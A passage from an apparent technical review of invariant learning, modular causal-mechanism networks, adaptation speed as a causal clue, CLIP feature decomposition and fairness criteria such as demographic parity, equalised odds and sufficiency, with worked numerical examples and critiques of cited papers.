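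Inferring environments therefore requires an outside assumption. XRM assumes that easy features are spurious, and EIIL assumes that the reference model has learned the wrong feature. Liu and colleagues alternate between grouping examples by their relation to the features that seem unstable and using those groups to find stable features. They assume that the relation between the unstable features and the target can change arbitrarily between environments.

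In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025), the user instead supplies the knowledge as a family of transformations, such as rotating a digit or changing how often its colour matches the label. The method then learns how often to apply each one during training, with a penalty that discourages it from settling on too few. With environments created this way, IRM reached 72.3% on Colored MNIST, compared with 66.8% for the standard environments and 72.2% for hand-chosen flip rates of 0.2 and 0.8.

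Much of this gain comes from the family of transformations. The learned flip rate averaged about 0.35, so colour matched the label only 65% of the time and predicted it less well than shape did. On rotated digits, accuracy rose from 65.8% with ordinary IRM to 94.2% with the adaptive method, but the adaptive method trained on all five test rotations and ordinary IRM on only two. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that users must still specify the transformations, and a user who can recolour the digits already knows that colour is a nuisance variable.

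### How different the environments must be

Even correct environments may differ too little to be useful. In the original Colored MNIST, the IRMv1 penalty on a model that uses only colour is tiny. If colour predicted the label correctly 70% and 100% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty would be nine times as large, because it grows with the square of the difference between the two accuracies. The penalty weight at which IRMv1 selects shape over colour would fall from about 19 to about 2.

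Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that larger differences between training environments also help ordinary training. They kept one Colored MNIST training environment at a flip rate of 0.1 and raised the other's rate from 0.2 to 0.5. The table gives accuracies in the test environment, where the flip rate is 0.9.

| Method | Flip rates 0.1 and 0.2 | Flip rates 0.1 and 0.5 |
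|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Fish (gradient matching) | 26.3% | 47.9% |
| EQRM (quantile risk) | 27.8% | 48.3% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

V-REx's 28.0% is far below the 68.7% Krueger and colleagues obtained with the same flip rates, so its success on this task depends heavily on training and tuning.

ERM uses only the pooled data, so the difference between environments can't by itself explain why ERM improved. Raising the second flip rate also reduced colour's average match with the label from 85% to 70%, which made colour less reliable than shape. Flip rates of 0 and 0.3 would differ more than 0.1 and 0.2 but give the same pooled data, so ERM would learn the same thing from both pairs. IRM uses the environment labels, and its larger gain suggests that the larger difference between environments helped too.

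Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same ambiguity. Increasing the number of environments from 3 to 30 brought the ERM solution closer to the causal one, but it also raised the average noise variance of the spurious feature from 2 to 15.5. The higher variance alone reduces the feature's weight in the pooled regression from 0.33 to 0.06.

Their theorems also set no minimum difference between environments. The main one assumes that the divergence between any two environments is at most α, and its error bound tightens as α grows. Identical environments satisfy this assumption for every α, so the bound as stated would guarantee the same success for them as for very different ones. How different the environments must be for a method to work depends on the amount of data, the penalty and how useful the spurious feature is in training.

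A network that relies on spurious features can also incur little IRMv1 penalty if its training loss is low. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the penalty's derivative can change. The penalty can therefore be small even if the network doesn't fit every training label exactly.

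They propose applying REx's extrapolation to the penalty instead of the risk. This requires the penalty to change linearly with the data distribution, so they square the derivative for each example before averaging. They report better accuracy than earlier variants of IRM on four image datasets. But squaring first prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, so noise in the target increases the penalty. In the linear example, the new penalty in the two environments is 400 and 1,600 for the causal feature X₁, and 92 and 172 for X₂. The penalty for X₁ is therefore larger in both environments and differs more between them.

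## Building networks from parts that match mechanisms

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and similar methods train a single predictor to use in all environments, so they aim to discard features such as X₂ in the linear example, which is an effect of the target and the better predictor in training. The more ambitious programme mentioned earlier gives a model a separate module for each mechanism, so that a user has to retrain only the modules whose mechanisms have changed. The model could then keep using X₂, but it would need some data from the new environment, whereas an invariant predictor needs none.

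### Changes that affect few mechanisms

The programme depends on the assumption that a small change in a distribution usually affects only some of the causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues called this the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis in 2021. Other ways of dividing up the same distribution don't have this property. The table shows this for the earlier example, when a disease that causes coughs becomes more common.

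| Description | Probability | 1% are ill | 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | ill | 1% | 10% |
| Causal | cough, if ill | 80% | 80% |
| Causal | cough, if healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Reverse | cough | 10.7% | 17% |
| Reverse | ill, if coughing | 7.5% | 47% |
| Reverse | ill, if not coughing | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Either set of three numbers describes the whole population. Only one number changes in the causal description, but all three change in the reverse one.

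With images, the difference can be much larger. If a moving finger makes an object fall, only a few positions change in a causal description of the scene, but many pixels change in the image. A change in lighting may alter every pixel.

The hypothesis can also help to find the causal graph. Data from one environment usually fit several graphs equally well. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) develop a score that favours graphs in which few mechanisms change between environments. They prove that it identifies the whole graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. However, the hypothesis is hard to test directly, because counting the changes requires knowing the mechanisms. It may also fail in ordinary cases, such as a new hospital with different patients, scanners and doctors.

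### Experts that compete for images

Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, tried to make modules specialise by having them compete. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST in ten ways: shifts of four pixels in eight directions, inversion of light and dark, and added noise. The learner received a mixture of altered digits and a separate set of unaltered ones. It had no information about which alteration had produced which image. The model consisted of ten small networks, called experts, and a discriminator that scored how much an image looked like an unaltered digit. Training worked as follows:

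1. Train every expert to copy its input, so that they all start from a similar point.
2. Give each altered digit to all the experts, and let the discriminator score their outputs.
3. Update only the expert with the highest score, so that it does even better on such digits.
4. Train the discriminator to distinguish unaltered digits from the outputs of all the experts.

An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise wins the noisy digits, trains on them and improves further. Training on noisy digits doesn't help it undo a shift, so other experts can win the shifted digits.

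In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one alteration. In the other three, one expert learned two and another learned none. A standard digit classifier was about 40% accurate on the altered digits, 99% on the originals, and close to 99% on the experts' outputs. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, which were not in their training data. When Parascandolo and colleagues applied noise, a shift and inversion to the same letter, they could recover it by applying the three matching experts in turn, although each training image had only one alteration. A single network with about twice as many parameters as all ten experts together learned to undo only one alteration.

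The specialisation depended on the starting point. Without the copying step, only one of ten runs gave arguably good results, because one expert could win many kinds of image early on and the others never caught up. Training for five times as long did not help. With 16 experts, six won no images and could be removed, but with only six experts, the classifier's accuracy did not exceed 72%. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) argues that competition alone doesn't make experts different enough, and adds a step that makes their outputs orthogonal to each other.

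The task was also unusually favourable, because every training image had exactly one alteration and unaltered digits were available. In an ordinary photograph, lighting and position affect the image together. Parascandolo and colleagues left such combined effects for future work.

### Speed of adaptation as a clue to causal direction

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed deciding how to divide a model into modules by measuring how fast it adapts. Suppose A causes B, and each can take N values. One model stores P(A) and P(B|A), and the other stores P(B) and P(A|B). With enough training data, both describe the training environment equally well.

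When P(A) changes but P(B|A) stays the same, the causal model has to re-estimate only P(A), which has N − 1 free parameters. The reverse model has to re-estimate both its parts, which have N² − 1 free parameters in total. The counts are 1 and 3 for N = 2, as in the table about coughs, and 9 and 99 for N = 10. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters that have to change, so the causal model should adapt faster. Its parameters for P(B|A) are already the best ones for the new environment, so their expected gradient is zero and training barely changes them.

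Bengio and colleagues tested this with N = 10, using 100 training distributions and 100 changes of P(A) for each. The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples from the new environment, and the two models performed equally well once they had seen enough examples.

The *meta-transfer objective* turns this difference into a training signal. Let p be the current belief that A causes B. After each change of environment, both models adapt to a few new examples, and training adjusts p to lower

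−log [ p · L(A→B) + (1 − p) · L(B→A) ]

L is the product of the probabilities that a model assigns to the new examples as it adapts, so a model that adapts faster has a higher L. Each step moves p towards the probability of A→B given the new examples. For instance, if p is 0.5 and the causal model has four times the L of the reverse model, that probability is 0.8, so p rises. In the experiments, p reached about 1 within 500 changes of environment for both N = 10 and N = 100.

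Real data may consist of pixels instead of A and B. Bengio and colleagues therefore also mixed two variables by rotating them, and trained an encoder with the same objective to undo the rotation. The encoder recovered both variables, but it was what they call the simplest possible encoder, with only one parameter to learn, the angle.

### When the wrong model adapts faster

The causal model's advantage in the number of parameters to re-estimate nearly disappears when the mechanism P(B|A) changes instead of P(A). With N = 10, the causal model may have to re-estimate 90 parameters and the reverse model 99. Adaptation speed also depends on how far each parameter has to move. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol and Bengio, 2020) used the distance between a model's old and new parameters as a measure of how long it takes to adapt. The causal model had a large advantage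 when the intervention was on the cause, but the reverse model sometimes had the advantage when the intervention was on the effect. This refutes the conjecture that the true causal model always adapts fastest.

The cough example shows how this can happen. Suppose each model stores its probabilities as log-odds, and the distance is the sum of the squared changes.

| Change | Causal model | Reverse model |
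|---|---|---|
| Disease rises from 1% to 10% | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| With 10% ill, a drug cuts coughing to 1% in everyone | 41.5 | 15.6 |

The reverse model adapts to the drug faster than the causal model, even though the drug changes three numbers in the reverse model and only two in the causal one. The causal model has to lower the chance of a cough separately for the ill and the healthy, from 80% and 10%, while the reverse model stores the overall frequency of coughing as one number and only has to lower it from 17%. Someone who inferred the causal direction from speed of adaptation would therefore conclude that coughs cause the disease.

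Later results give the idea partial support. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), causal models adapted slightly faster than other structured models, and their updates were concentrated in the modules for the variables that had changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute to the models. If only the distribution of that attribute changes, the causal and reverse models must change the same parameters, and they adapt equally fast. In the other cases the paper analyses, the causal model starts at least as close to the new parameters as the reverse model, though one of these cases requires an extra condition.

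### Recurrent modules that are active only when needed

In a video of two balls, each ball moves on its own most of the time and affects the other only when they collide. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) presents a network designed for such data. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. An ordinary one connects every part of this state to every other. To represent six independent processes separately, it would have to learn to set five-sixths of these connections to exactly zero.

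Goyal and colleagues instead divide the state among several modules, each with its own parameters. The modules exchange information through *attention*, which computes a weighted average. A module sends out a query, each available item has a key, and items whose keys match the query better get more weight. Each time step has four stages:

1. Every module compares its query with the current input and with an empty input of zeros.
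2. The modules that give the least weight to the empty input become active. The designer fixes their number in advance.
3. Each active module updates its state using its own parameters, while the inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The active modules use attention to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones.

One test required networks to read a short sequence of characters, wait through blank inputs, and reproduce the sequence. The wait lasted 50 steps in training and 200 in the test. The modular network's loss stayed at 0.00, while the loss of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, rose from 0.00 to at least 3.56. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, had a test loss of 0.54. A plot showed that a different set of modules was active during the wait, which suggests some specialisation.

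In another test, the networks read handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM (same state size) | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
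| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

With four active modules, the network did much better than the others at the two larger sizes. With five, it did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19, so the gain depended heavily on how many active modules the designer chose. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

The network also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls differed from the number in training. Doubling the LSTM's size barely changed the gap. On Atari games, the modular network scored substantially lower without the competition for input but still beat the LSTM, so part of its advantage there must have come from something else.

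These results show that the design can work under some new conditions, but not that one module represents one ball. The network was not retrained for the tests with longer waits, larger digits and more balls, so those tests don't show whether updating a few modules would be enough to adapt it.

### Stable and varying parts of CLIP's features

Large pretrained networks offer another starting point, because their features may already contain the causal variables, mixed together. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, has one encoder for images and one for text. Without further training, it can classify a picture by comparing the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

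In *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* (2025), Song, Zhao and colleagues tested CLIP on Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs. A classifier trained on CLIP's features from three camera sites was right 60.2% of the time at a fourth site, compared with 83.0% for one trained at that site. Fine-tuning the image encoder on some species reduced average accuracy on other species at new sites from 34.5% to 24.6%.

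To explain such failures, they assume that the label influences two groups of hidden factors and that the environment influences only one of these groups. For example, a bird's species affects both the shape of its beak and the apparent colour of its feathers, but only the apparent colour changes between day and night. They also assume that CLIP's features are A·z, where z contains all these factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Some linear operation M must then recover the stable factors from the features.

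To find M, Song and colleagues use pairs of inputs with the same stable factors and different varying ones. M should give the same result for both members of a pair, so

M · (features of one − features of the other) = 0

They make these pairs in two ways. One is to alter images, for example by blurring them, rotating them or changing their colours. The other is to have the language model GPT-4o describe each image and then rewrite the description, changing details that shouldn't matter for the classification. In its description of a painting of a dog, for example, it replaced an earthy background with a sky-blue one. They then look for directions in the feature space that preserve as much information as possible and vary little within a pair. CLIP's weights stay fixed.

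The table gives accuracies on new environments. The average covers five image datasets, including the wildlife photographs, from DomainBed, a standard collection of tests for domain generalisation.

| Method | Average | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 68.2% | 34.2% |
| The same, using only the stable part | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| Classifier trained on CLIP's features | 74.4% | 60.2% |
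| The same, using only the stable part | 80.6% | 66.5% |
| CLIPOOD (an earlier fine-tuning method) | 78.6% | 60.4% |

On wildlife species absent from the training data, the method reached 50.2%, compared with 24.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was better on species in the training data, at 63.6% compared with 56.6%.

The gains are clear, but they don't establish that M isolates a causal mechanism. The edits are interventions on the varying factors only if they leave everything relevant to the label unchanged. Recolouring a bird may change something relevant, as noted earlier, and the rewritten captions depend on what GPT-4o treats as relevant. The linear form A·z also requires CLIP's comparisons of images and texts to match those of an ideal model. Song and colleagues infer from CLIP's strong performance that it can meet this condition.

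They also state a theorem that using only the stable part of the features gives a strictly lower worst-case error than using all the features, if the stable part contains enough information. The proof uses an upper bound on the ordinary predictor's error as a lower bound, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Their causal diagram also leaves out any effect of the environment on the label, so it implies that class frequencies are the same everywhere. Even so, using the stable part raised a classifier's score from 41.4 to 46.1 on a larger wildlife dataset where the mix of species varies between sites.

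Despite its title, the work produces one stable set of features rather than replaceable modules, which makes it closer to IRM than to the competing experts. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, make the link to IRM explicit. They treat the words for a class as causal factors and the rest of a prompt as the environment, and prove that a version of CLIP's training objective with a restricted vocabulary is then equivalent to IRM's invariance condition. They use this result to design an extra training stage for CLIP and report substantial improvements in new environments.

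### Whether the modules match the mechanisms

Dividing a network into modules doesn't ensure that each learns a different mechanism. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested this on artificial data generated by known rules. When a system assigned each example to the right module from the start, each module specialised in its own rule. Systems that had to learn the assignment often *collapsed*, leaving some modules largely unused, and their modules specialised poorly. Both problems grew worse as the number of rules increased, even though modules should be more useful when there are more rules.

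Ordinary networks could in principle develop modules without being designed to. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for such modules by training masks, which switch individual weights on or off, to find the weights a network needs for a particular function. The networks did not tend to learn solutions that combine reusable functions in new ways.

One reply is to build in the right division. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) considers targets of the form

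f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are functions of one variable. A network with a separate block for each input learned such a function and remained accurate far outside the training range. When the target was a bell-shaped Gaussian function, ψ₁ and ψ₂ should be quadratic, and the blocks' outputs were indeed quadratic curves. They matched only up to a constant factor and an added constant, because the rest of the network can compensate for both. This shows that modules can learn the right component functions if someone already knows which inputs belong together.

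In these tests and in the one with altered digits, the researchers could check the modules because they had generated the data themselves, but no one has a list of the true mechanisms behind ordinary photographs. *Identifiability* theorems offer a different kind of assurance by giving conditions under which any model that fits the data must have recovered the true hidden variables, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

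*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies a theorem of this kind by Lachapelle and colleagues to biological data. The environments are interventions whose targets are unknown. If each intervention affects few hidden variables, and the pattern of effects meets the theorem's other conditions, a model can recover the variables up to their order. For each intervention, the model learns a mask that marks which variables the intervention shifts. The theorem assumes that mechanism shifts are sparse, so a good fit doesn't by itself confirm that they are.

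Knowing which mechanisms have changed may be enough to decide what to retrain. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) tries only to find the hidden variables whose mechanisms change between environments, without recovering the full causal graph or how the variables combine to produce the data. It still assumes linear relations among the hidden variables, an assumption users can't check directly because they never observe those variables.

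## Fairness: hiding the group or giving scores the same meaning

When the environments are demographic groups, choosing what to hold constant across them means choosing how to treat people. One approach removes all information about a person's group from the features, so that positive predictions are equally common in every group. Another lets the model use anything that predicts the outcome, as long as people with the same score are equally likely to have that outcome, whatever their group.

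### Preparing data for users nobody can monitor

Deleting the sex or race column from a dataset doesn't hide a person's sex or race, because other columns, such as occupation or postcode, correlate with them. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) therefore trained a mapping from personal records to new features that keep as much information as possible about each person except their group. They imagine an impartial party that builds the mapping and a vendor that sees only the new features and builds a classifier for its own purposes. If the features are independent of the group, anything the vendor computes from them is too, so any classifier it builds satisfies demographic parity.

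Madras and colleagues describe a commercial version of the problem in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). A data owner sells records to a company that predicts who will be interested in a product, and the company sells these predictions to advertisers. The company profits from accurate predictions and may favour some groups, intentionally or not. The owner can't control the company's classifier but can choose what data to supply.

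Zemel and colleagues' method describes each person by their similarity to a small set of *prototypes*, which are points in the same space as the original records. The probability that person x belongs to prototype v_k is

P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

where d is a distance. Training moves the prototypes to lower a weighted sum of three terms:

- the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype, summed over the prototypes
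- the error in reconstructing the original records from the prototypes
- the error in predicting the label

Each prototype also has a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction for a person is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's probabilities. Two groups with the same average probabilities therefore have the same average prediction.

One test used 45,222 census records, with sex as the hidden attribute and high income as the label. The average probability of each prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues then reused the features to predict age. The difference between the sexes in average prediction was more than 97% smaller than with a predictor trained on the original records, and accuracy was less than 7% lower.

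The age predictor was linear, and the guarantee depends on this. The vendor receives each person's full list of probabilities, and equal averages don't make these lists independent of the group. Suppose there are two prototypes, and everyone in group A has a 50% probability for each. In group B, half the people have 99% for the first and 1% for the second, and the other half have the reverse. Both groups average 50% for each prototype, but a vendor who accepts only people with more than 90% for the first takes half of group B and nobody from group A. The impartial party could prevent this by releasing only one prototype per person, drawn at random with that person's probabilities, but the vendor would then have less information.

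### Training an adversary to find the group

With neural networks, researchers can use the same kind of adversary as in domain-adversarial training. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Edwards and Storkey trained an encoder, a predictor for the label, a decoder that reconstructs the input, and an adversary that predicts the group from the features. Training usually alternates between the adversary and the other three parts. The encoder receives a weak gradient if the adversary is too accurate, and an uninformative one if it is not accurate enough. Edwards and Storkey therefore considered pausing the adversary when its accuracy exceeds about 90%, and the encoder when that accuracy drops below about 60%.

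Louizos and colleagues proposed the *variational fair autoencoder* at about the same time. It gives the group directly to the decoder, so the features don't have to contain the group for the decoder to reconstruct a record. The training objective also pulls everyone's features towards one fixed distribution. Information about the group can still leak into the features, so Louizos and colleagues penalise the maximum mean discrepancy between groups. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) adds an adversary to a similar model for the same purpose.

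The group may still be recoverable from the features even when an adversary fails to find it. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that after training against a weak adversary, a stronger one might still recover some of the information. Zemel and colleagues found that a linear predictor could identify the group much less accurately from the new features than from the original records, but they note that this check applies only to that kind of predictor. The two-prototype example would pass such a check because no linear rule identifies the group, yet a simple nonlinear rule identifies it perfectly. A data owner should therefore train several new classifiers to predict the group from the finished features before releasing them, since a vendor could do the same.

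### The cost of equal prediction rates

Suppose that 50% of the loan applicants in group A would repay, and 20% of those in group B. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity predicts repayment for the same share q of both groups. The earlier counting argument for shares of 50% and 90%, which gives a stricter limit than Zhao and colleagues' general bound, then shows that

error in A + error in B ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.3

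Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B repay. A perfect predictor violates demographic parity because it predicts repayment for different shares of the two groups. If a predictor predicts repayment for 35% of each group, at least 15% of its predictions are wrong in each group. If it predicts repayment for 50% of each group, all its predictions for group A can be correct, but at least 30% of those for group B are wrong.

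Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that people from one population may be much more likely to succeed at university than others, and that a university presumably wants to admit students who will succeed. They also point out that equal rates don't ensure fair treatment within a group. An employer could interview the same share of each group but deliberately choose unqualified people from one group, expecting them to fail.

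### Treating groups as environments

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper on invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with a dialogue in which a student suggests using groups as environments. An invariant predictor would then treat people with the same relevant features the same way, and this treatment would be the best one for every group. The dialogue doesn't name a fairness criterion, but Creager and colleagues link the idea to sufficiency. IRM's condition amounts to sufficiency when the representation is a single score and the outcome is yes or no.

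A score is also *calibrated* if it equals the average outcome among the people who have it, so 90% of people with a score of 90% repay. A perfect predictor satisfies both conditions, however different the groups' base rates are.

Most scores are imperfect. The following made-up example has 800 applicants in each group and the same base rates as before.

| Group | Applicants with score 90% | Of these, repay | Applicants with score 10% | Of these, repay |
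|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 360 | 400 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 700 | 70 |

A lender approves everyone with a score of 90%. The next table applies four fairness criteria to these decisions. It matches each criterion with a condition on environments, largely following a comparison by Creager and colleagues.

| Fairness criterion | Condition on environments | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
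|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Invariant representation | Share approved | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equalised odds | Conditionally invariant representation | Share refused, among those who would repay | 10% | 44% |
| | | Share approved, among those who would not | 10% | 1.6% |
| Sufficiency | Equipredictive features, as in IRM | Share who repay, at scores of 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
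| Equal risk | Equal risks, as in V-REx | Share of wrong decisions | 10% | 10% |

The decisions satisfy sufficiency and equal risk. The two error rates add up to 0.2, less than the minimum of 0.3 under demographic parity. But the lender refuses reliable applicants in group B more than four times as often as those in group A.

### Why the criteria conflict

No better choice of cut-off would remove this difference while keeping the meaning of an approval the same. Let p be a group's base rate. Among the people whom the lender approves, the ratio of those who repay to those who default is

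[p / (1 − p)] × [share of repayers approved / share of defaulters approved]

Equalised odds makes the second factor the same in both groups. The first factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the odds of repayment after an approval are four times as high in A. If the lender wrongly refused 10% of the repayers and wrongly approved 10% of the defaulters in each group, 90% of the approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 69% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) published formal versions of this conflict. Apart from degenerate cases, sufficiency and equalised odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

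Sufficiency also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ, as the arithmetic with cows and camels showed for features in general.

Ordinary training may come close to sufficiency without any added constraint. With enough data, the score approaches the true probability of the outcome given everything in the record, which includes the effect of group membership if the record reveals the group. Creager and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Lydia Liu and co-authors, who reached this conclusion for models with convex losses. The result doesn't extend to neural networks, but researchers can apply the IRMv1 penalty to them.

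IRM and ordinary training differ more when the same feature means different things in different groups. Zemel and colleagues give the example of one community where high grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sport is a better predictor. If a model is given the group, it can use the right feature for each applicant, and its scores can satisfy sufficiency. Restricting it to features that mean the same thing in every group discards much of this information. The restriction makes sense if the model will later be used on unknown groups, but a university usually knows which groups its applicants come from. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024), which also aims at sufficiency, cautions that applying methods such as IRM directly to fairness is not straightforward.

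### Calibrated scores that ignore relevant information

A lender can also satisfy sufficiency with scores that are too coarse. Suppose it ignores the differences within group B and gives all 800 applicants a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, because 160 of them would repay. But if the lender approves only scores above 50%, it refuses everyone in group B, including the 100 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying. A lender could do this deliberately by leaving out variables that distinguish reliable applicants in one group, or by scoring that group by neighbourhood alone. IRM's condition doesn't rule this out, because nobody in group A has a score of 20% to compare them with.

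One reply is that IRM also minimises the total error. The coarse score doubles the number of wrong decisions in group B from 80 to 160, so training would favour the finer score if the data allowed it. Another is to require calibration in smaller groups too, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 as *multi-calibration*. If most of group B's reliable applicants have steady jobs, for example, a score of 20% is badly wrong for applicants in B with steady jobs, and multi-calibration would forbid it. If the lender's records contain nothing that distinguishes reliable applicants in group B, perhaps because banks have served fewer of them, neither remedy works and the lender needs better data.

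### Toxic comments and the groups they mention

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested whether IRM makes comment moderation fairer. They used about 450,000 news-article comments, which annotators had labelled for toxicity and for the identities mentioned. About 28% of the comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A model trained on such data may learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

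Each environment in this study contains equal numbers of comments that do and don't concern a given identity, so the environments are not the groups themselves. Half of the comments in each environment are toxic. The environments differ in how toxicity is linked to the identity, with the same percentages as in Colored MNIST. Among comments about the identity, 80% are toxic in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Adragna and colleagues suggest that sub-forums with different attitudes could provide such environments naturally.

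They turned each comment into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model, then trained a logistic regression with ordinary training (ERM) or IRMv1. The table gives results in the test environment. The error gap is the difference in error rate between comments that concern the identity and comments that don't, averaged over the two types of error. The parity gap is the difference in how often the model labels the two groups of comments toxic.

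| Identity | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, IRMv1 | Error gap, ERM | Error gap, IRMv1 | Parity gap, ERM | Parity gap, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

IRMv1 was more accurate for three of the four identities and had a smaller error gap for all four, though the improvement for neurodiversity was slight. Adragna and colleagues also count the smaller parity gaps as an improvement in fairness, but these are hard to interpret because a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 80 points. In the test environment, 10% of the comments about the identity are toxic, compared with 90% of the others. The error gap is the better measure here because it would be zero for a perfect classifier.

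To check that IRMv1 had reduced the model's reliance on identity, they added a variable indicating whether each comment concerned a given identity. Averaged over the four identities, accuracy fell by about 12 points with ERM and 3 points with IRMv1. This supports their explanation, although both models remained far below the 80% accuracy they estimated for a model unaffected by the spurious link.

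Adragna and colleagues then looked for the stable feature that IRMv1 was using, which appears to have been the length of the comment. When they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which tends to be larger for longer comments, test accuracy was 62.3% with IRMv1 and 56.5% with ERM. When they used the average of the vectors, which contains no information about length, accuracy fell to 50.0% with IRMv1 and 12.0% with ERM. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, and its relation to toxicity would probably be different on a platform that limits the length of posts. Comparing the two training environments could not reveal this, because both came from the same news sites. The researchers also used test data to choose the settings for both methods.

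### Filtering features before training

In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) try to use one method to achieve both accuracy in new environments and calibration in every group. They adapt multi-calibration by requiring that a score be calibrated in every environment, including those absent from training. The trained predictor doesn't need the protected attribute as an input, which matters where the law restricts the use of that attribute.

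Their method looks for features Φ such that two averages are the same in all training environments, for every classifier u in the allowed class:

E[u(Φ(X)) · Y]

E[u(Φ(X))²]

With linear classifiers and squared error, the normal equations determine the best feature weights from these averages, so the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The conditions don't depend on the final classifier, so the method can first discard the features that fail them and then train on the rest. Li and Zhang prove that the resulting classifier is calibrated in new environments under two main assumptions. Any features that would fail in some possible environment must already fail in training, and the allowed classifiers must be able to represent the average outcome given the features.

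The requirement is stronger than sufficiency because the second average depends only on the distribution of the features. In the loan example, the average squared score is 0.41 in group A and 0.11 in group B, so the method would reject the score even though the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. In the earlier linear example, it would also reject the cause X₁, because the variance of X₁ differs between environments. The method therefore requires some matching of the features as well as a stable relation to the outcome, and it is of little use when base rates differ substantially.

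Li and Zhang did not test their method on demographic groups, so their experiments are a limited test of fairness. They used simulated data and images of digits with a frame whose shade was correlated with the label. For images of 1s and 7s, the frame matched the label 90% and 60% of the time in training. When it matched only 20% of the time in the test, the error was 1.48% with their method and 1.53% with ordinary training. For 0s and 6s, the error was 0.98% in every test environment with their method and ranged from 0.72% to 1.19% with ordinary training. In the simulations, they measured calibration by the average error in each environment, which can be zero if errors at high scores cancel errors at low scores.

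### When removing the group can improve accuracy

Researchers have also used fair representations to improve a model's accuracy for disadvantaged groups, with mixed results. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, attribute some of the confusion to three aims that researchers often fail to distinguish:

- equal rates of some kind across groups, even at a cost in accuracy
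- high accuracy for each group on data like the training data
- high accuracy for each group on new data that lack a bias present in training

They prove that removing information about the group can't serve the second aim. In their example, a model diagnoses skin lesions from photographs in which one part shows the lesion and another shows the person's skin tone. A well-trained model uses skin tone only if it adds information about the diagnosis in the training data, so if it adds none, removing it changes nothing. If it does add information, and the test data have the same distribution, removing it discards information that would be useful there too. The argument assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from simpler features when data are scarce.

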